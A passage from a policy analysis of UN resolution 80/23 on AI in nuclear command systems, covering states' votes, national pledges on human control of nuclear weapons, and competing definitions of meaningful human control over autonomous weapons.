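Part of that case is that governments have not agreed on what AI is or what human control means. Russia argued that if governments make commitments in undefined terms, each can interpret them as it likes, and the Assembly would be prejudging the outcome of difficult talks on military AI that are far from finished. India, which abstained, also said there was no common understanding of some of the concepts.

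Russia is right that the terms are undefined, as statements by some of the resolution's supporters show. Iran welcomed the draft for stressing the need for "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in it. Switzerland voted yes but complained that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

Russia's argument that common understandings must come first is a good reason to write a more careful text, but a poor reason to have no text at all. Paragraph 3 already asks governments to develop those understandings. States have also often agreed on a rule before agreeing on its terms. For example, they have adopted a series of treaties against particular kinds of terrorism without settling on a general definition of terrorism. And if everyone must accept the definitions before anyone makes a commitment, a single government can postpone the commitment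 indefinitely.

The dispute over "control" matters a great deal, but the dispute over what counts as AI matters less than Russia suggested, because paragraph 1 covers nuclear command systems whether or not they use AI.

Russia also objected to the forum. It argued that AI in nuclear systems is inseparable from strategic stability, broadly the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss such a sensitive subject. The two issues are connected, because the danger of a faulty warning program depends partly on how quickly the other side's missiles could arrive and whether one's own would survive them. A resolution about software cannot settle either of those questions.

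But other countries would suffer from a nuclear war that began with a computer error, so they have a legitimate interest in how the nuclear-armed states prevent one. The resolution does not stop those states from holding their own talks, and paragraph 3 directs the subject to existing bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament, where all nine have seats.

### Secrecy and scope

China was more favourable, finding "commendable elements" in the draft's approach to reducing nuclear risk. It said that it had always kept its own nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. It abstained because, in its view, some paragraphs put too much weight on the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as NC3 without properly addressing the concerns of the nuclear-weapon States. Pakistan similarly complained that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how states with nuclear weapons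 treat the publication of sensitive information about their command systems.

Both statements reflect a reasonable worry that published details could help an enemy. A country with a small arsenal may depend on secrecy more than one with thousands of warheads, so complying with a request to publish doctrines and report on how they are applied could harm some states more than others.

However, paragraph 2 asks only for voluntary information and lets states withhold whatever national security requires. A government can also promise human control without revealing anything useful. Pakistan did so in the same speech, saying that only humans should make decisions on using nuclear weapons.

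China's objection is harder to meet because it is partly to the subject itself, nuclear command systems, which redrafting the resolution could not remove. China may also have considered that even a voluntary request becomes awkward to ignore once the Assembly repeats it every year. The day before, it had objected to attempts to turn some countries' transparency measures into a uniform standard, but it was speaking about a different draft, sponsored by Japan. It did not say this about resolution 80/23, so the connection is a guess.

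Pakistan also thought the resolution too narrow. In regions with nuclear weapons, it said, AI decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems could escalate a conflict even if they are not part of NC3. This is a good point, especially for India and Pakistan, which have fought each other repeatedly. But it is a weak reason to abstain, since a resolution on one danger doesn't prevent another on the rest, and the Assembly adopted its wider resolution on military AI in the same session. It also fits badly with Pakistan's concern for secrecy, because a resolution that also covered conventional forces would reach many more systems that governments prefer not to discuss.

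### Supporters with reservations, and Japan

Mexico presented the resolution as a modest first step that would cost the UN nothing and create no new process. Consultations had started in July. Mexico said that if the Assembly did not address the problem, the risks would grow and could end in catastrophe. Australia argued more practically that a yes vote would send a "demand signal" that other countries expect human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that openness about doctrine could build the trust that disarmament needs. It also encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon States, because they have to manage the risk.

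Other supporters thought that Mexico had already conceded too much. Egypt voted yes but regretted that the text had given up much of its ambition, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), which covers the speeches of 3 November. Egypt added that the nuclear-weapon States had turned their backs anyway. Its account supports the impression that the qualifiers in paragraph 2 were concessions, though it did not say which passages had changed or who had asked for the changes.

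Zimbabwe shared the sponsors' worry that a demand for human control might seem to make the weapons acceptable. In its written explanation, Zimbabwe (2025) said that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use". It called for "total and uncompromised" human control, which is stronger than anything in the resolution, and insisted that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. The preamble already includes that last point, so the resolution gives little support to the reading Zimbabwe feared. But governments sometimes consult explanations of vote when they later argue about what a text meant, and they could consult Zimbabwe's.

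Switzerland gave the most careful criticism of any supporter. It praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations, but wanted a clearer plan for the follow-up work and more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war. It abstained on the preamble's technical paragraph because the paragraph mixed malfunctions and break-ins, which can affect any digital system, with weaknesses specific to AI. It also thought the wording might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

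The criticism about mixing is correct, because an intruder can break into a command network that contains no AI, and an ordinary program can crash. The point about direct causes is also fair as long as a person stands between the software and the weapons, because an error then has an effect only if that person believes it. But the person offers little protection without the time and means to question it.

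The technical paragraph received 21 fewer yes votes than the full resolution, partly because fewer delegations voted on the paragraph. South Korea opposed the paragraph but abstained on the full resolution. Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to support the paragraph, which does not easily fit the simple explanation that nuclear powers play down the dangers.

Japan abstained on the technical paragraph and on the whole text. It called the subject important and said it valued Mexico's revisions, but explained that a text has to balance the opportunities and risks of AI. Japan still voted for paragraph 4, as did Belgium and Canada, which also abstained on the whole text. These three governments wanted the Assembly to keep discussing the subject even though they would not endorse the text. France, Britain and the United States could have voted the same way without contradicting their joint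 explanation.

### Opposing a demand for what they already promise

The last of the three sentences in the joint explanation repeats the allies' commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The resolution they did not support demands something very similar. Their position is consistent, since a government can keep a promise and still dislike someone else's text about it. But the only reason they gave is that benefits are missing from the resolution, which is too weak to explain a no vote, so any fuller explanation has to be inferred.

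Their lawyers may have seen a difference between the two commitments. The allies promise control over "critical" actions, which each government can define for itself, while the Assembly demands control and oversight of the command systems as a whole. An official responsible for hundreds of old and new programs might well prefer the allies' version. The wording makes this explanation plausible, but no official has said that it was the reason.

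Another possible explanation is that they object to the Assembly setting the terms. A government can reword its own pledge whenever it likes, but other countries can use a yearly resolution to ask what it has done. The best evidence for this is the votes on paragraph 4, where five nuclear-armed states opposed even putting the subject on the next agenda. The United States, however, may have opposed the paragraph because it wants fewer votes in general. In its own *Explanation of vote* (2025), it asked sponsors to bring their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years and said that disarmament was not suffering from a shortage of conferences, though it did not apply this to resolution 80/23 in particular. Britain and France did not make that request in the joint explanation.

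The sponsors' wider aims may also have counted against the draft, since all six original sponsors belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the three allies reject. But when the allies listed four other drafts that they disliked for mentioning the treaty, they did not include this one. The omission suggests that the sponsors' connection to the treaty was not decisive.

The votes are not evidence that these governments want to keep open the option of handing nuclear decisions to machines, though they do not rule it out, and several of the same governments told the committee the opposite. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026) found the pattern of votes unsurprising and thought that it entrenched existing concerns about regulating how these states use their weapons. The votes fit the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states that ORF describes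 better than a divide between rival blocs, since Russia voted with the United States, and India with Pakistan. The fit is imperfect because many allies without nuclear weapons of their own abstained.

The most likely explanation is that most of these governments accept human control as their own policy but do not accept that the Assembly may demand it of them and then follow up. This is an inference, but it fits the votes on paragraph 4 and the speeches by Russia and China. It would also explain why states that agree on little else refused to support the same text.

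The sponsors could partly test whether these objections explain the votes by revising the draft to include a paragraph on how AI might prevent a false alarm. This would meet the only objection that France, Britain and the United States made, and one of India's. If the three allies still voted no, they would need to give a different reason.

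## What the nuclear powers have pledged on their own

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, but six have pledged human control in their own statements. The pledges differ mainly in what a person has to control. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". An older pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The resolution is broader than either because it covers the command systems as a whole.

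### What each wording allows

Suppose a warning satellite detects 200 heat sources in one hour, including gas flares, wildfires and sunlight reflected off clouds. A machine-learning program discards 199 before any officer sees them and passes the remaining one to officers as a probable missile. They report it to the president, who decides what to do.

The US-China wording allows this because a person made the decision, and it sets no conditions on how the evidence reached that person. It would allow the filter even if a discarded reading would have shown that the alarm was false.

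The three allies' formula may forbid the filtering program. That depends on whether choosing what the officers see is "critical to informing" the decision, which is hard to deny when all the president's evidence has come through the filter. If it is critical, humans must control it and be involved in it, so a program that discards 199 readings without human review would break the promise. The allies could keep the program and comply by having an officer review what it discards, or by letting it rank the readings without removing any. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and none of the three has published a list. One of them could reply that the officer who checks the surviving track against radar is all the human involvement the formula requires.

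The wordings also differ on what happens after the decision. If a president ordered a strike and software then passed on the order and fired the missiles with no crew involved, a human would still have controlled the decision. The allies' wording rules out such automation much more clearly, because it covers "executing" as well as "informing".

### Where the allies' formula comes from

The usual source for the formula is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to that year's NPT review conference. The three governments promised, "consistent with long-standing policy", that people would control and take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" their national decisions on nuclear use. This promise is the seventh of the paper's nine measures for reducing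 nuclear risk. Another is to have procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. The paper does not mention AI.

The allies offered these as measures that the conference could endorse, but it ended without an agreed final document. A few weeks earlier, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain had promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI in its strategic systems.

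The United States made its pledge in October 2022, in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. The review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". "In the loop" normally means that a system cannot act until a person approves, which is stricter than the "involvement" in the joint paper. Because the pledge includes decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, it also covers the information and orders a president would need to end a nuclear war.

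The sentence ends a passage on accidental and unauthorized use, in which the review argues that American sensors are reliable, that missile crews are not on a "hair trigger", and that the President would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios. The review therefore presents the human in the loop as one of several safeguards. This safeguard would offer less protection if the President had less time than the review assumes.

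Resolution 80/23 gives a misleading account of who made this pledge. Its preamble attributes the wider formula to France and Britain only, and mentions the United States only for its narrower affirmation with China. But the United States co-wrote the 2022 paper, and all three countries repeated the formula when they explained their votes against the resolution.

### The clause that the United States dropped

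In February 2023 the State Department tried to turn the allies' formula into a wider norm by publishing a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices that it invited other governments to endorse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, one of these practices was that states "should maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* wrongly described this as keeping AI out of nuclear weapons employment altogether. The clause called for human involvement but did not forbid the use of AI.

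*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, counted twelve sets of practices in the declaration and reported that no other country had announced its endorsement by the end of October 2023. In November the State Department released a revised version, which did attract support. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), does not mention nuclear weapons.

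*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) reports that the State Department dropped the clause to win signatures, because many prospective signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would seem to accept them as legitimate. Zimbabwe later had the same worry about resolution 80/23. With the clause gone, 31 governments signed at the start, and more than 50 had signed by March 2024. Given that motive, the omission is not evidence that Washington had changed its own policy. Depp expected it to have little effect on that policy because the posture review still contained the promise.

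### The REAIM summits

The formula reappeared the following year in the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The Netherlands and South Korea started this series of summits in 2023. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that the blueprint's language is similar to that of the 2022 working paper. The blueprint also says that human control is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which probably made the wording easier to accept for governments that had objected to the clause in the American declaration.

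Nearly 60 countries, including the three allies, endorsed the blueprint. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reports that China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint covered military AI in general, so China could have objected to something other than the nuclear clause, despite what the headline suggests.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its principles, including France and Britain but not the United States or China. Press accounts of the principles mention human responsibility for weapons that use AI and clear chains of command, but not a nuclear clause like the one agreed in Seoul. The Seoul blueprint therefore remains the most widely endorsed statement of the allies' formula, and the United States is still among its endorsers.

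### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Two months after the Seoul summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They did not sign a joint document, but the accounts their governments published separately nearly match on human control of nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both presidents "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) reports that they "stressed" the same need.

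Neither sentence mentions AI, but in both accounts the surrounding paragraph is about cooperation on AI. The American paragraph also records that the leaders stressed developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", while the English version of the Chinese account has nothing equivalent. Affirming a need is also weaker than the allies' "we will maintain", a promise about their own conduct.

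American officials had reportedly been pressing a reluctant China for such a statement. The Lowy Institute suggested that the Chinese account may reflect that reluctance, since it leaves the sentence until the end of its main text. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why China had accepted this after refusing the text in Seoul. He declined to explain and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement a year earlier.

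The difference in wording may partly explain this. China stayed out of a text that covered both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the actions that inform and carry out that decision, then two months later accepted human control of the decision alone. It may be unwilling to promise anything about its warning and communications software, which would fit its later complaint that resolution 80/23 touched on sensitive matters. This is a guess, and China may have preferred a statement with one other great power to a text that dozens of countries had negotiated.

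Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He presented the affirmation as a first step, saying "you need to start somewhere", because he worried that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

### American law

Congress has dealt with the subject in the annual acts that authorize defence spending. The act for 2022 ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, command systems and attack-warning systems. The review covered the systems that the later pledges concern, though it was not specifically about AI.

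The act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, is more direct. It states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. This is stronger than a press readout because a new president cannot repeal it alone, but the act sets no penalty and does not ban any spending. Its examples concern only the execution of orders, not the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima affirmation addresses. Only the allies' formula expressly covers the information that reaches the president before that decision.

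In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced a stricter bill, which would have barred the use of federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025. The ban would have given officials a legal reason to refuse such a system, but it would have applied only to launch, not to warning or planning software.

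The executive branch also has its own rules. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions an explicit nuclear prohibition in a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024. The framework published with the memorandum told agencies not to use AI to remove the human in the loop from the critical actions described in the posture review. This instruction is more useful than the act's to officials who buy and run software, but any president can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

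### The other nuclear-armed states

In March 2024 Depp could find no statement on human control of nuclear weapons from India, Pakistan or Israel. India and Pakistan have since promised human control of nuclear use, both in the First Committee in October 2025. Pakistan's promise, like the Lima affirmation, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are statements by diplomats rather than published doctrine, and the two countries have no known joint pledge. A joint pledge would be more useful to them than to most, because they fought for several days in May 2025, when India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

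Russia has made no known public pledge of this kind. In May 2024 an American official said that Washington would welcome a statement from Russia and China like the allies', and only China has since made one. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president but does not limit what software may do before or after that decision. Depp describes Russia as a champion of nuclear systems that blur the line of human control, a description that would fit Perimeter.

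There is some unofficial evidence of agreement. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reports that in confidential meetings, experts from all five nuclear-weapon States, including Russia, accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. In her 2025 brief, Saltini also found a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. Experts can't commit their government, but their views make it less likely that Russia is silent because it plans to automate the decision. It could equally be silent because it thinks nuclear powers should settle such questions in talks among themselves.

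Israel is not known to have made a pledge either. It could hardly make one about its own nuclear weapons without acknowledging that it has them, but it could endorse the principle for all nuclear-armed states.

North Korea also has no known pledge to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces, but provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may be an order to surviving officers to fire without waiting, or a threat meant to discourage an attack on the leadership. It does not show that a machine would launch the weapons, though the word "automatically" suggests that the government was not trying to reassure others about human control.

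### Where the pledges stand in late 2026

The allies' formula is the more secure of the two because it has outlasted the administration that wrote it into the posture review. France, Britain and the United States repeated it together in October 2025, nine months into Donald Trump's second term.

The status of the Lima affirmation is less clear. When Sullivan was asked in 2024 whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he answered "No, obviously not." Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks had followed by early May 2026.

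Several analysts hoped that the two presidents would repeat the affirmation when they met in Beijing that month. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that doing so would also help the NPT review conference, then under way. There is no public sign that they repeated it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the technology issues between them. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Beijing later confirmed the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

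They met again in Washington in late September. Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions on the technology, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and American officials had already announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

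The closest thing to a reaffirmation came after a third meeting that year, in Shenzhen in November. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi both wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as adding that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

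A nuclear strike is a major military action, so this understanding overlaps with the Lima affirmation, but it also covers conventional operations. It is weaker in other respects. Bessent spoke of people being "involved", which is less than being in control. If "SI" means only superintelligence, the understanding would not apply to the modest program that filters satellite readings. It also rests on a television interview with a finance minister, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. It is best treated as a new and looser understanding, since neither government is known to have restated or withdrawn what Biden and Xi affirmed.

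The table gives the position in early December 2026. The entries for India and Pakistan paraphrase their statements.

| State | Date | Wording | What humans must control | Form | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and United States | Nov 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Matching sentences in separate accounts of a meeting | Not withdrawn; no known restatement |
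| China and United States | Nov 2026 | Humans "always be involved"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Military decisions that use advanced AI | Oral account by a US official | New; unexplained |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Jul 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Critical steps before and after the decision | Joint working paper | Reaffirmed Oct 2025 |
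| United States | Oct 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Critical steps in starting and ending nuclear use | Policy review | Previous administration's text; joint formula reaffirmed |
| United States | Dec 2024 | AI should not compromise safeguards or "positive human actions" | Safeguards, validation and execution of orders | Statement of policy in law | Enacted; no penalty |
| India | Oct 2025 | Humans stay in control | Nuclear use | UN statement | Subject taken up again in 2026 |
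| Pakistan | Oct 2025 | Only humans should decide | The decision | UN statement | No known change |
| Russia | – | No known pledge | – | – | – |
| Israel | – | No known pledge | – | – | – |
| North Korea | – | No known pledge | – | – | 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation |

### What a pledge costs and what it can do

A political pledge is a public statement of what a government intends. Unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding, and no legislature has to approve it. The United States gave up nothing new in Lima, since it had already made a wider promise. China may have given up a little more. Its arsenal is much smaller than America's, so it may have more reason to fear a surprise attack, and a country that fears losing its leaders in one has some reason to want a system that would retaliate without them.

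The allies' formula could constrain governments more, because it applies to equipment that armed forces actually want to buy. An official proposing a new warning filter can expect to be asked where the human is, and a sceptical engineer or lawyer in the ministry can cite an agreed sentence. This may be the most useful effect of such a pledge, although there is no public example of a government changing or cancelling a nuclear system because of it. A government that broke its pledge would also lose credibility with allies and rivals, but only if the breach were discovered.

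Older nuclear pledges suggest what to expect. In 1994 the United States and Russia promised to stop routinely aiming their missiles at each other. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still lists aiming at the open ocean as American practice, so the United States has kept the pledge for decades without a treaty. But the pledge gave up very little, since crews can restore the old targets within minutes. The pledges of 1991 gave up more. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both governments carried out much of what they had promised, though the United States later accused Russia of not finishing.

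The 1991 pledges were not legally binding either, yet they required sacrifices and changed a great deal, so Lima's lack of legal force is not by itself a reason to dismiss it. But Bush and Gorbachev named kinds of weapons and said what would happen to them, while the Lima affirmation does not specify any system or require any action.

Its main achievement so far has been diplomatic. Chatham House thought its most important effect was perhaps to show that major powers could agree on the subject at all. The General Assembly then quoted it in resolution 80/23 and urged other states to make similar declarations. Such agreement matters more now that formal arms control is doing badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the NPT conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology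 Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

Shanahan worries that this consensus against letting a machine order a launch draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the armed forces gives leaders false confidence in what they think they know. In May 2026, CNAS proposed that China and the United States move their discussion of AI in nuclear operations from presidents to working-level experts. Those experts could start with a question the presidents did not address, such as whether either country lets software discard warning data before anyone has seen it.

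## What counts as meaningful human control

None of the nuclear powers' pledges defines "control", "involvement" or "in the loop". The fullest attempts to define such terms come from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have argued over "meaningful human control", the idea that a person needs enough information, time and authority for their control to be more than a formality. They agree much more about the standard's purpose than about what it requires.

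### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. The British government had just assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group asked what that assurance covered and called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". The word "individual" mattered because a commander could approve a month of bombing and leave a program to pick each target, thereby controlling the campaign without controlling each attack.

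In a memorandum to diplomats that November, the group set out three requirements. The people planning and carrying out an attack must have adequate information about the target, why the system suggested it, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

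The diplomats were preparing for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group, which works by consensus, agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. These state that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but they do not include the phrase "meaningful human control".

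### The main definitions

Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 began *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) with two premises that they thought almost everyone accepted. One was that a machine should not apply force without any human control at all. The other was that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without any real grasp of the situation, is not in control either. From these they derived four elements:

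- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a capacity to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, were wary of a standard that ordinary weapons would fail. A crew that fires a homing missile over the horizon can neither see the target nor call the missile back, yet few people would say the crew has lost control of its weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they therefore proposed three requirements. Operators must make "informed, conscious decisions" about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target,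 the weapon and the context. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, well enough to make control effective. Unlike Roff and Moyes, Horowitz and Scharre did not require a chance to intervene after firing.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted a definition that would also fit self-driving cars. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each action. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a commander would hold fire because soldiers are surrendering, a system under that commander's control must hold fire too. The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions can be traced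 to at least one person involved in its design or use, who must understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them to account for its effects.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on the weapon's task. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates, and on the situations in which forces use it. It also wants humans to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. These measures are meant to narrow the task until the user can foresee what the weapon will do. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates this by contrasting a tank, which is always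 a military object, with a bus that carried soldiers for a while but may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes it.

The United States avoided the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. It added that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. This wording works well for a homing missile, which steers itself after launch. The word "judgment" also implies thought, and a person can have full control of a weapon without thinking about its use. The wording's weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also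 decides what level of judgment is appropriate.

### Control, oversight and the loop

Governments often use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" interchangeably. If a warship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a human in the loop means the gun tracks a missile but holds fire until an officer approves, while a human on the loop means it fires on its own unless the officer stops it. The terms differ in what happens when the officer does nothing, but neither indicates what the officer knows or how much time the officer has.

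Control is the power to decide what the gun does, including the power to stop it. An officer in the loop, who approves each shot, may have little control if approval has become a habit. The captain decides where to sail and whether to switch the gun on, and so has considerable control without approving any shots. Oversight is watching and reviewing what the gun does, with the ability to step in. An engineer ashore who studies the gun's records and can have it taken out of service exercises oversight, but learns of a mistake too late to prevent it.

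Responsibility means having to answer for the result. It should go with control, but it can fall on someone who had very little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. An officer whom the navy blames for failing to override the gun in three seconds is an example. A state can therefore keep a human responsible, as the 2019 principles require, while giving that person almost no control.

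The nuclear commitments mix these terms. France, Britain and the United States promise "involvement" alongside control. Involvement is the weakest of the terms, because even someone who only types up an order is involved in it.

### Three operators

Three imaginary cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a program proposes 300 targets during a shift, and an operator who must approve each one approves them all. In the second, an operator supervises an air-defence gun and has eight seconds to veto each shot. In the third, an officer helped to test a missile-warning program and understands it well, but during an alert receives only its summary: attack likely, high confidence. The verdicts in the table are inferred from the definitions, whose sources do not discuss these cases.

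| Definition | Approves everything | Eight seconds to veto | Understands the system, sees only a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails if approval is a reflex | Doubtful | Fails on information |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails unless each decision is conscious and informed | Can pass if the decision to switch the gun on was informed | Probably fails on information |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails if a good reason to refuse would change nothing | Can pass if the gun responds to the right reasons | Passes on tracing; tracking uncertain |
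| ICRC limits | Depends on the limits set beforehand | Can pass with narrow limits | Largely untested |
| US directive | The design may pass even if the operator does not | Can pass | Depends on what is "appropriate" |

An operator who approves all 300 proposals may still have control, because all of them may have been sound. The test is whether the operator would have refused a bad one. A supervisor can check by including a few proposals known to be wrong, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some operators would approve those too. The tracking condition identifies this problem most precisely, because under it an operator has no control if the outcome is the same whether or not there is a reason to refuse. The American wording is the least helpful here because it mainly concerns what the design allows a person to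 do, although the directive also contains a separate instruction for operators to use the weapon with appropriate care.

Eight seconds may be enough for an operator to answer a simple question they have prepared for, such as whether one of their own aircraft is in the area, but it is too short to investigate an unfamiliar question. At the Geneva talks, Singapore cited air defence in opposing an edit that would require people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Its delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully, so the requirement would contradict the idea of autonomy. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the exchange.

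Singapore was right about the eight seconds, but its example works because the captain exercises most of the control earlier, by deciding to switch the gun on for a few hours, in a particular stretch of sea, against a particular kind of target. This is a reasonable way to control a gun that fires at missiles, but it becomes less reasonable as the range of targets widens and the potential harm from a mistake grows.

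The officer with the summary may understand the system and still lack the information she needs about the case in hand. She may know that the program sometimes mistakes sunlight on high cloud for a rocket plume, but she can't use that knowledge because the summary doesn't include the cloud or the angle of the sun. Every senior commander works from summaries, but a commander can ask a staff officer how she reached her conclusion and send her back to check. A program's summary is acceptable if the officer can check it in a similar way, by looking at the readings behind it or at an independent sensor before she has to decide.

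### What states agreed in 2026

By the last year of the experts' mandate, "meaningful" had already gone from the negotiating text. The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase reads like a compromise between the campaigners' "control" and the Americans' "appropriate" and "judgment". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

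The draft still contained much of what the campaigners meant by "meaningful", but in different words. It listed limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, as well as timely deactivation and a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. It also included understandable displays, training, and measures against automation bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) welcomed the measures on displays and training because users' understanding of a system is a key component of meaningful human control.

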